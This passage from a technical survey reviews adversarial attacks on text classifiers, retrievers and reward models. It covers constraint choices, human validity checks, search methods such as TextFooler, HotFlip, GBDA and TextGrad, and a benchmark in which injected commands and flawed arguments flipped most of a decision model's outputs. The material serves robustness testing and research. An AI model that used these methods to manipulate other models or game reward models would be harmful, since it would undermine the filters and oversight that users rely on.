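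A tester chooses the constraints to suit the threat model. A student who wants to slip a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs to keep the grammar correct. People who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered the file and do not mind, so the non-suspicion constraint is irrelevant. The semantics constraint is used only to keep the correct label fixed, and it can fail to do so. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

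### How much attack success depends on the constraints

Morris and colleagues then checked whether two well-known synonym attacks met these constraints. TextFooler replaces important words one at a time in a greedy search, and GeneticAttack mutates and recombines a population of candidate texts in a genetic search. Both attacks' developers had reported high success rates and said that their examples kept the original meaning.

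The researchers collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. Online workers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the threshold for a valid example. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

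The wording of the question affects how people answer. Earlier studies asked people how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word alters the meaning.

The examples also did poorly on the other constraints. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some of these were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun, which occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Workers shown a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

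Morris and colleagues next built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and used LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. They chose both thresholds by asking people to judge pairs at different levels of similarity. The average rating for preserving meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews, and workers' accuracy at spotting altered texts fell to 58.8%.

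Under a word-similarity limit, a sentence limit and a grammar check, TextFooler's attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets tested. On Yelp reviews it fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. Removing only the word-similarity limit raised it to 74.6%, while removing only the sentence limit raised it to 22.9% and removing only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. Most of TextFooler's success on Yelp therefore depended on words that were not close synonyms.

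Morris and colleagues concluded that models are fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar. But a strict threshold also excludes some valid edits. TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for a review in which TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", a swap that many readers would accept. The low success rate measures robustness to a smaller set of edits, much as a test at 2/255 would for images, and doesn't show how robust the models are to the larger set.

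The same study corrected a mistaken comparison between the two attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that greedy search was better. But the two attacks also had different constraints. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under each of two sets of constraints, on the same model and 1,000 film reviews:

| Constraints | Success with greedy search | Success with genetic search |
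|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Genetic search was slightly better under both sets of constraints, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with less than 4 for changing the search.

The per-example union of an attack ensemble is meaningful only if every attack uses the same perturbation set. If each attack kept its own default limits, the union would mostly reflect the loosest ones. A stronger search could also produce examples that differ more from the original text. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, followed a greedy attack on four film reviews and found that as it pushed the model further towards an error,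 it replaced more words and the similarity to the original fell. They therefore made few changed words and high similarity explicit goals of the search.

### What people make of the altered texts

Attacks other than TextFooler and GeneticAttack also produce invalid examples. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to check the output of three representative attacks. They found that 25.5% of the examples were valid for the attack that used replacements fitting the context, 20.0% for the one that used synonyms and 31.5% for the one that introduced typing errors. An altered text counted as valid only if the original label was still correct and the part that determines the label kept its meaning.

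Figures this low can invalidate a robustness estimate. Suppose a model answers 100 inputs correctly and an attack makes it fail on 80, which gives a robust accuracy of 20%. If only a quarter of the 80 altered texts are valid, the attack has broken only 20 inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 80%. It may still be much lower, because an attack usually moves on from an input after its first success, and an invalid example can therefore prevent it from finding a valid one.

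In a second check, Chen and colleagues measured how validity falls as the edits grow. Three annotators voted on 50 successful examples for each type and amount of editing. The table gives the share they judged valid for six of the types, with the character edits as a malicious user might make them:

| Edit | Size measured by | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Characters changed | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% |
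| Look-alike characters | Characters changed | 100% | 98% | 94% | 86% |
| Synonyms | Words changed | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| Words that fit the context | Words changed | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Different inflections | Words changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| New sentence structure | 1 − embedding similarity | – | 28% | 6% | 2% |

Figures in the same column can't be compared when the changes are measured differently, since changing 10% of the characters can affect most of the words. But synonyms and inflections use the same measure, and when 5% of the words were changed, 44% of the synonym examples were valid, compared with 100% of the inflection examples. No single limit on the number of changed words would suit both. More than half the synonym examples were invalid even at the smallest size, so a tighter limit on editing cannot replace a check on meaning.

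*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest of these human studies, found milder effects. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word attacks. Participants correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Accuracy on the altered texts ranged from 55.4% for two attacks that use masked language models, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, to 87.5% for an attack that uses genetic search. For TextFooler, it was 85.9%.

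Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the different questions they asked participants. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to label a text as positive or negative, so a review could lose much of its meaning and still be labelled correctly. When the same participants compared altered texts with their originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.11 on a four-point scale. The different questions may also explain why the studies disagree about whether the size of a change matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and correct labelling, although larger changes made the meaning less clear.

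Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the changed texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Grammar checking was a poor substitute for their judgement. Participants reported new errors in 40.6% of the changed texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

### Attackers who need not write naturally

A test that excludes every suspicious-looking text also excludes much of what real attackers do. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should begin with the attacker's actual goals, and they propose an attack based on simple rules. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) makes a practical case for character edits. A spammer would need inside knowledge of the model or unrestricted access to its predictions to find a synonym that fools a filter, but anyone can insert underscores, misspell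 a name or write a word as it sounds.

Dyrmishi and colleagues object that spam, hate speech and fake news are ultimately meant for people. A scam message fails if its readers cannot understand it or do not trust it. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out of their study because readers notice them easily and spelling checkers can often undo them.

The objection supports the semantics constraint but doesn't justify requiring natural writing everywhere. An insult with a misspelled word is still an insult, and its author may not care whether it looks odd, whereas a phishing message that imitates a bank has to look genuine. If a spelling checker would undo the typing errors, the tester can include it in the model under attack and measure whether it helps. Typing errors and odd characters therefore belong in the threat model for abuse and spam filters, with a limit that keeps the text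 readable.

In Salman and colleagues' test of spam filters for text messages, the limits on edits follow from the attacker's goal. Visible edits may change only the 500 most frequent keywords in spam, and at most one character in each. Links, email addresses and phone numbers must stay as they are, since a scam with a broken link is useless to the sender. Invisible characters and look-alike letters have separate rules because they leave the message's appearance unchanged.

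Attacks that imitate human misspellings often produce ones that people don't write. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) examined the misspellings of offensive words generated by TextBugger, an attack known for simulating human typing errors. Only 51.6% of them occurred in Reddit comments and 7.1% in comments on online news. A rule that permits only misspellings people have already used would be more realistic, but it would exclude new ones. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* points out that a short list of obviously readable substitutions covers only part of what people can read.

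### Validity checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often have people or language models check their examples, and the results vary widely. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the worst result. Its attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of its examples kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper suggests that a masked language model supplied antonyms and that deleting words broke the syntax. The sample was narrow, since all of it came from one fact-checking dataset and 96% targeted a single adversarially trained model.

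In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people rated how realistic a statement was, given a summary of the events. The original statements averaged 3.89 and two kinds of altered statement averaged 3.83 and 3.85, with no statistically significant difference. These ratings don't show how closely the altered statements matched the originals, because an altered statement could fit the summary and still differ from the original in its details.

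Checks can also test whether people can still do the task with the altered text. For questions about a passage, the altered passage is a fair test if people can still find the answer in it. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) had two annotators try to answer from the altered passage, and a third settled their disagreements.

*LBA* (2026), which presents an attack that uses only a model's final label, had ten volunteers label examples from five attacks. For film reviews averaging 20 words, the volunteers agreed with the original label in 62.8% to 70.4% of cases, depending on the attack. For reviews averaging 215 words, the range was 64.4% to 90.6%, with agreement above 86% for four of the five attacks. A long review usually contains enough other evidence to keep the original label clear despite a few bad substitutions. The study also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge examples made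 with fewer queries, and its agreement with the original labels fell in similar ranges.

LBA's search combines four of the usual measures into one weighted score, with half the weight on the share of words changed and a quarter on embedding similarity. An example that changes the meaning can therefore still score well if it alters few words, whereas Morris and colleagues' scheme requires an example to pass every constraint. Even the attack that did best in the study's human evaluation kept the original label for only 70.4% of the short reviews.

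A tester can also remove unreliable types of edit before the main experiment. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used 23 persuasion techniques to reword factual claims. An annotator checked 690 reworded claims, 30 per technique, and the study dropped the eight techniques that left the correct verdict unchanged in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining 15 left it unchanged in 90.22%. This takes far less work than checking every example, but about one in ten of the accepted claims is still invalid, which is enough to distort a comparison between two similar models.

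Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a stricter definition of equal meaning. They accept a reworded question only if a language model judges that it and the original entail each other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Checking only that the original entails the rewording would let an attacker delete information, such as by changing "The film is long and dull" to "The film is dull", and checking only the reverse would let an attacker add information.

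Running this judge on every candidate would be impractical for attacks that generate thousands of them. These attacks instead use embedding similarity during the search, and Sharma and colleagues run the judge on the finished examples before counting any as successes. Errors by the encoder therefore waste some of the search but do not inflate the success rate, as long as the judge catches them.

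## How attacks search for text edits

Once a tester has decided which edits to allow, the attack has to find one that fools the model. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each word has 10 permitted substitutes, and the attacker may change at most three words. Changing one word gives 20 × 10 = 200 versions. There are 190 ways to pick two words and 100 ways to replace each pair, which gives 19,000 more. There are 1,140 ways to pick three words and 1,000 ways to replace them, which gives another 1,140,000. Including the original sentence, the perturbation set has 1,159,201 members.

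A tester could try all of them on a small model, and this exhaustive search is a useful check on short texts. It soon becomes impractical as the text gets longer or the attacker may change more words. A 200-word review has more than 1.3 billion versions with the same three changes, and the 20-word sentence has about 6.7 × 10²⁰ if the attacker may change every word.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into a goal, a transformation that proposes edits, a list of constraints and a search method. The transformation and constraints define the perturbation set, and the search method determines which perturbations the attack tries and in what order.

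### Why a gradient step does not give a word

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The rest of the network computes with these vectors, so a white-box attacker can calculate the gradient for the embedding of "film" and shift that embedding slightly in the direction that raises the loss, just as PGD changes the value of a pixel. But the new vector lies between the embeddings of actual words, so no text produces it.

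Rounding to the nearest word doesn't solve the problem. If the word closest to "film" is at distance 1, every step shorter than 0.5 rounds back to "film" and the attack makes no progress. A step long enough to reach another word leaves the small area where the gradient is reliable, so the new text may have a lower loss than the original. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that image attacks shift many pixels slightly at once, but replacing every word with a neighbour in the embedding space ignores grammar and produces odd sentences.

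Attacks search for text edits in two ways. Some ignore the gradient, submit real edited texts to the model and monitor its scores. Others use the gradient to choose which real edits to try.

### Ranking words and replacing them one at a time

TextFooler, a synonym attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), has two stages and needs only the model's scores. Morris and colleagues later tightened its constraints.

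The first stage ranks the words by importance. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If a review scores 0.90 for "positive" and 0.55 without the word "riveting", that word has an importance of 0.35. When a deletion changes the model's answer, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. It then drops common function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

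The second stage works down the list. For each word, TextFooler does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 words with the most similar vectors, using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech, puts each into the sentence and discards any that lower the sentence's embedding similarity too far.
3. It submits the remaining versions to the model. If any of them changes the answer, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops.
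4. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most, and moves on to the next word.

For the 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, ranking the words takes 20 queries and testing the replacements takes at most 200. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler used 166 queries per review and lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On news articles averaging 885 words, it used 4,403 queries per article and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%.

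Greedy search takes little compute because it never undoes a swap, but this also makes it miss some adversarial examples. Suppose a model gives the correct label a score of 0.9, and the attack needs to push it below 0.5. Swap A lowers the score to 0.7, while swaps B and C each lower it only to 0.8. B and C together lower it to 0.4, but no combination that includes A gets it below 0.55. A greedy search takes A first and cannot undo it, so it fails even though B and C would have worked.

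*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two stages but finds substitutes differently. It measures each word's importance by replacing the word with BERT's blank symbol instead of deleting it. It then runs BERT once on the whole original sentence and takes the top predictions at each position as substitutes. Leaving the original word visible steers the predictions towards that word's meaning. If "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would be as good a guess as "cat".

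Rare words are harder to replace because BERT splits them into pieces and predicts replacements for each piece. With 50 predictions for each of three pieces, the attack must rank 125,000 combinations by perplexity. BERT also predicts antonyms, so Li and colleagues used a synonym dictionary to remove them when attacking reviews.

On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack left a BERT classifier with 5.1% accuracy after an average of 273 queries. TextFooler left it with 6.6% after 743, and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack left it with 31.0% after 6,137. The attacks draw on different substitutes and apply different constraints, so these figures don't show which one searches best.

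### Searching with a population

A genetic search keeps many edited texts at once instead of following one sequence of edits. Alzantot and colleagues start with 60 copies of the sentence and change one word in each. They choose the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. They keep the four of its eight nearest neighbours that a language model ranks as the best fit for the context, then insert the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

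Each text's fitness is the model's score for the wrong label. The fittest text passes unchanged into the next generation. The attack produces each of the others by picking two parents, with fitter texts more likely to be picked, and taking each word at random from one of them. For example, it may combine the changes in "horrific acting, terrible plot" and "terrible acting, horrific plot" to produce "horrific acting, horrific plot". It then changes one more word in the new text. The search stops when a text fools the model or after 20 generations.

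This search succeeded on 97% of film reviews against a small recurrent network that classified them. A greedy search with the same word changes but no population succeeded on 52%.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted particle swarm search, a method modelled on flocking birds. Each of 60 particles is a version of the sentence. The search records the best version each particle has reached and the best that the whole swarm has reached. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the swarm's best. A "velocity" for each word sets how likely that word is to change. Early on, particles mostly copy from their own best versions, so they explore different parts of the perturbation set. Later they gather around the swarm's best.

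Each particle may also receive a random word change, with a probability of 1 minus twice the share of words already changed. The probability is 80% for a sentence with a tenth of its words changed and zero for one with half its words changed.

### Search methods under equal conditions

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while holding the perturbation set fixed. They attacked BERT and an older recurrent network on restaurant and film reviews and on pairs of sentences, using three sources of substitutes: neighbours in an embedding space, the thesaurus WordNet, and HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. They allowed each attack unlimited queries.

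They also tested two simpler methods. Plain greedy search tries every substitute for every word before each change and keeps only the best resulting text. Beam search does the same but keeps the best few texts, so with a width of at least two it could find the pair B and C in the earlier example.

For three changes to the 20-word sentence, importance ranking needs at most 20 + 30 = 50 queries. Greedy search needs 200 + 190 + 180 = 570, and beam search with a width of eight needs up to 3,160. Even 3,160 queries would cover less than 0.3% of the perturbation set.

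The table gives attack success rates for BERT on Yelp reviews and the average number of queries per successful attack when the substitutes came from embedding neighbours.

| Search method | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 61 |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 189 |
| Genetic search | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 5,098 |
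| Greedy search | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 810 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm search | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 20,279 |

Changing from embedding neighbours to HowNet raised every search method's success rate by more than 40 points, while changing the search method within a column made a difference of at most 25 points. The perturbation set therefore mattered more, as Morris and colleagues had found, but the search method still mattered a good deal. With embedding neighbours, the swarm found adversarial examples for 47.2% of the reviews, so TextFooler's search method, importance ranking by deletion, missed more than a quarter of the reviews that had one.

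The differences nearly disappeared on short texts. On film reviews, with embedding neighbours as the replacement words, beam, genetic and swarm search each succeeded on 21.8%, and greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with only 35 queries. Because such different methods had such similar success rates, there were probably few successful edits left for any of them to find.

Genetic search used more queries than a beam search of width eight in 11 of Yoo and colleagues' 15 settings, but it had a higher success rate in just one. Particle swarm search performed best on long texts, but across the settings it needed about six times as many queries as the beam search for an average gain of 1.2%. Beam search also changed the fewest words.

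The best search method also depends on the query budget. Importance ranking did well on reviews when the attacker had few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts or limited time, and beam or swarm search otherwise.

All these searches need the model's scores. When the model returns only a label, most single edits have no visible effect. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore starts by picking 30% of the words and replacing them with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original in meaning, for as long as the label stays changed. A genetic search refines the result.

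### Estimating a swap from the gradient

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, uses the gradient without taking a step. It treats each character position as a row of switches, one for every character in the alphabet, with only the current character's switch set to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if the attacker turned each switch up. Replacing character a with character b turns one switch off and another on, so

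estimated rise in loss = (gradient for b) − (gradient for a).

If the gradient is 0.2 for the current character and 1.1 for a replacement, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.9. One forward pass and one backward pass give these estimates for every possible swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 single swaps, and a search without gradients would need a separate query for each. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted label of a news story from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%).

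The same formula works for words. The estimate is the dot product of the loss gradient with respect to the original word's embedding and the difference between the two words' embeddings. HotFlip avoids the rounding problem because it searches a list of real words for the one whose embedding lies furthest in the direction of the gradient.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line from one character or word to its replacement. A swap is a large step, so the actual change in loss can be very different. HotFlip therefore makes one change at a time, recalculates the gradient for the new text, and runs a beam search over sequences of changes. When it could change up to a tenth of the characters, it fooled a character-based news classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong answer.

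HotFlip did far less damage with words than with characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to match the original's part of speech and have a similar embedding, and they did not replace function words. Under these constraints, HotFlip found adversarial examples with one or two swaps for only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. The model was a convolutional network from 2014, so the low figure reflects the strict constraints more than the model's robustness.

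### Optimising probabilities instead of words

The remaining approach turns the choice of words into a smooth optimization problem. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents GBDA, which searches for a table of probabilities from which to draw adversarial texts. The table has a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that makes 600,000 numbers, all of which the attack can adjust by gradient descent.

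To calculate the loss, GBDA gives the model a weighted average of word embeddings. If a position has a probability of 0.7 for "film" and 0.3 for "movie", the model receives 0.7 times the embedding of "film" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "movie". This vector lies between words, like the result of a gradient step, but it is always a mixture of known words in known proportions.

A model can behave differently on mixtures than on real text, so GBDA keeps the mixtures close to real tokens. Before each calculation, it uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random numbers to the table and sharpens each row so that one token usually receives most of the weight. In the limit of complete sharpening, this is the same as drawing a real token with the probabilities in the table.

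GBDA also adds two penalties to the loss, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for changes in meaning from the original. When the optimisation ends, it samples texts from the table and tests each on the model, stopping at the first success or after a set number of tries. The sampled texts also work against other models, including ones that return only a label.

GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy on news articles to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack. However, GBDA's two penalties discourage large changes but don't prevent them. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker could discard sampled texts that exceed hard limits, but they checked only whether the model misclassified each text. Without such limits, GBDA has no fixed perturbation set, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with BERT-Attack's.

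### TextGrad

TextGrad, by Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, brings the limits back and separates two decisions that GBDA makes together: where to edit and what to put there. Like BERT-Attack, it first asks a masked language model for a list of substitutes at each position. It then uses two sets of variables:

- zᵢ is 1 if the attack changes position i and 0 if it leaves that position alone. The z values may add up to at most k, the permitted number of changes.
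- uᵢⱼ is 1 if the attack chooses substitute j for position i and 0 otherwise. For each position the u values add up to 1.

TextGrad lets all these variables take any value between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities. In each iteration, it draws 20 real versions of the text, calculates the gradient on each, averages the gradients and moves the variables one step. It then projects the variables back to the nearest permitted values.

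PGD's projection has an equivalent for these probabilities, though it had none for sentences. Suppose that after a step three positions have z values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and k is 1. The values add up to 1.5, which is more than k allows. Subtracting 0.2 from each and replacing the negative result with 0 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the nearest permitted point.

TextGrad uses a form of Carlini and Wagner's logit loss that falls to zero once the model changes its answer. After that, only a second term for fluency has any effect, so TextGrad works only on making the text read better. On all five datasets, five iterations were enough for TextGrad to beat the query-based attacks it was compared with.

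In 2022 Hou and colleagues ran six attacks on two versions of BERT trained to classify short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. One version had ordinary training, while the other was also trained on TextFooler's adversarial examples. Each attack could change up to a quarter of the words. BAE-R is another greedy attack that takes substitutes from a masked language model, and BBA is a slower attack that also relies on queries.

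| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, trained against TextFooler | Perplexity, ordinary / trained | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 43.6% | 431 / 496 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4% | 76.4% | 411 / 358 | 1.69 |
| BAE-R | 86.6% | 77.5% | 287 / 303 | 1.15 |
| BBA | 86.0% | 65.8% | 421 / 555 | 9.41 |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 79.7% | 314 / 382 | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 81.8% | 266 / 285 | 3.65 |

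The first five attacks had success rates within four percentage points of each other on the ordinary model, but they were not interchangeable. Training against TextFooler nearly halved TextFooler's own success rate but protected the model much less against the other five attacks, which still succeeded on 65.8% to 81.8% of the reviews.

In a separate test in the same paper, a BERT model trained against TextFooler kept 49.70% accuracy under TextFooler, 20.81% under BERT-Attack and 16.03% under a stronger setting of TextGrad with 20 iterations and 10 restarts. Testing with only TextFooler would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy about threefold.

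TextGrad wasn't a safe substitute for the other attacks either. Another model, trained against TextGrad, kept 50.58% accuracy under TextGrad but only 33.94% under TextFooler and 27.62% under BERT-Attack. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 80.40%, compared with 93.14% for the ordinary model.

The six attacks don't all use the same list of substitutes, so part of TextGrad's lead may come from its list rather than its search. Hou and colleagues checked this with a greedy attack that used TextGrad's list. Against the ordinary BERT, it succeeded on 87.8% of the film reviews and 60.4% of the news articles, compared with 93.5% and 74.5% for TextGrad. Better searching therefore accounts for about six points on the short reviews and 14 on the longer articles. The number of words the attacks could change mattered more. When they could change only 5% of the words, TextGrad's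 success rate on film reviews fell to 31.6% and TextFooler's to 14.6%.

TextGrad's texts also had the lowest perplexity in the table, though that is weak evidence of validity.

### Attacks on text scoring models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied the same searches to models that score texts instead of sorting them into classes. They attacked retrievers, which find passages that match a search query; rerankers, which sort the passages found; and reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.

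Models that score or rank text have no correct label to overturn, so attacks on them need a different definition of success. For a retriever or reranker, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage ranks first. For a reward model, the attacker edits an answer that people rejected and succeeds if it scores higher than the one they preferred.

This removes most of the usual limits on the size of the change. An attacker who wants to push an irrelevant page to the top of a search doesn't need to preserve the page's meaning. The definition does assume that the edits don't make the passage relevant or the rejected answer good, but this is less obviously true after hundreds of edits.

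Tamber and colleagues used one beam search for three kinds of edit: simple changes, such as inserting a character or swapping two words; token replacements chosen by HotFlip's estimate; and token replacements proposed by a masked language model. Each step keeps 16 texts and tries 16 edits to each. With a limit of 512 steps, the search tests up to 131,072 candidates for one text, far more than the older attacks on classifiers.

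On models without special training, the attack success rate for every kind of edit was at least 99.7% for the retriever, 93.8% for the reranker and 93.3% for the reward model. When most attacks succeed, the success rate no longer distinguishes the models, so Tamber and colleagues also report how many steps the search needed. They warn that smaller search budgets make models look more robust than they are.

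The reward model's results show how unevenly training helps. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Against HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Against several attacks | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

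Training against HotFlip swaps made them much harder to find and also helped against simple edits, but swaps from the masked language model still worked almost every time. HotFlip uses the attacked model's gradient, while the masked language model attack needs no access to that model's weights. Even before the training, the masked language model attack took about half as many steps as HotFlip on the reward model. On the retriever, HotFlip was faster, taking 16 steps compared with 34. A tester would therefore have to run both attacks.

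Training the reranker against other kinds of edits did not protect it from inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the passage's score in 21.1% of trials. The rate was slightly higher after training against simple edits (23.0%) or HotFlip swaps (21.8%), while training against insertions cut it to 0.2%.

### Word edits against current models

Researchers still use older attacks to test new defences. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) included TextFooler and PWWS, a greedy synonym attack from 2019, among its three tests because the standard toolkit offered little support for newer methods. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) criticises such attacks for taking their substitutes from outside sources without adapting them to the model under attack, and trains its own attack by reinforcement learning instead.

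The older attacks can also suit a new task poorly. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a detector of malicious web requests, which look little like ordinary prose. The detector kept between 63.23% and 83.92% accuracy under four black-box word attacks, and TextFooler had the lowest success rate of those tested. An attack that ranked words by their gradients was more effective.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests word edits on Jev, a much newer kind of language model from TypeSafe that returns a decision instead of text: a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. Web services use it to screen messages or route support requests. Jev returns its probabilities, so a black-box search can use them to guide its edits, as TextFooler does.

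Twelve attacks edited questions that Jev had answered correctly. Language models then reviewed the edited questions and discarded those whose correct answer had changed. Jev answered only 0.17% of unaltered questions wrong when they were repeated, so chance explains almost none of the results below.

| Edit | Most queries allowed | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Characters within words | 1,024 | 24.1% |
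| Synonyms | 256 | 9.1% |
| Rephrasing a sentence | 64 | 8.0% |
| Adding a flawed argument | 96 | 77.2% |
| Adding a command to give a certain answer | 96 | 92.0% |

Synonym attacks that had fooled BERT on more than 80% of film reviews changed fewer than one in ten of Jev's decisions. The difference is not all due to the newer model. Hu and colleagues discarded 31% of the synonym edits because they changed the correct answer, and stricter constraints had also sharply lowered TextFooler's success against older models. The choice of questions may have helped Jev as well. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer was the one Jev had given consistently over ten runs, so its answers to these questions may be unusually stable.

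Small edits still required a search. In a sample of the character, synonym and rephrasing attacks, the attacker's first edit changed only 0.8% of decisions. Successful synonym attacks took a median of 109 queries and successful character attacks took 578, so a tester limited to 100 queries would have missed most of the successful attacks of either kind.

Hu and colleagues also sent the edited inputs to eight open models of the same type, without searching again. The three kinds of small edit together changed between 6.1% and 12.2% of those models' correct decisions. These figures are lower bounds, since a search aimed at each model could have changed more decisions.

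Flawed arguments were more effective and easier to find. In one case, a customer asked how many virtual cards they could create per day, and Jev correctly chose the option about limits. Character edits, synonyms and rephrasing all left its confidence at 1.00. Adding an argument that the answer had to be the account balance changed the decision, with a confidence of at least 0.96. Successful attacks that added arguments or commands needed a median of 24 queries. No search method could have found these attacks by swapping words, because they add whole sentences.

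## Which changes to a recording count as small

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks that many researchers use for testing, has 16,000 samples per second, so a ten-second clip has 160,000 samples. As with images, a gradient step on a recording gives another recording, and clipping the change to each sample enforces an l∞ limit.

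A change to a recording can have a small lp norm and still be audible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that minimising the lp norm of a change makes it invisible in an image but leaves audible noise in a recording.

A recording with audible noise can still be valid, since people can often transcribe speech correctly over a hissing phone line. As with edited text, whether people notice the change is a separate question from whether the recording is valid.

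### Signal-to-noise ratio

The usual limit is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the l2 norm of the recording x with that of the added change δ:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) decibels (dB).

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means quieter noise. A minimum SNR of 20 dB allows noise with up to 10% of the recording's norm, 30 dB allows about 3.2%, and 40 dB allows 1%.

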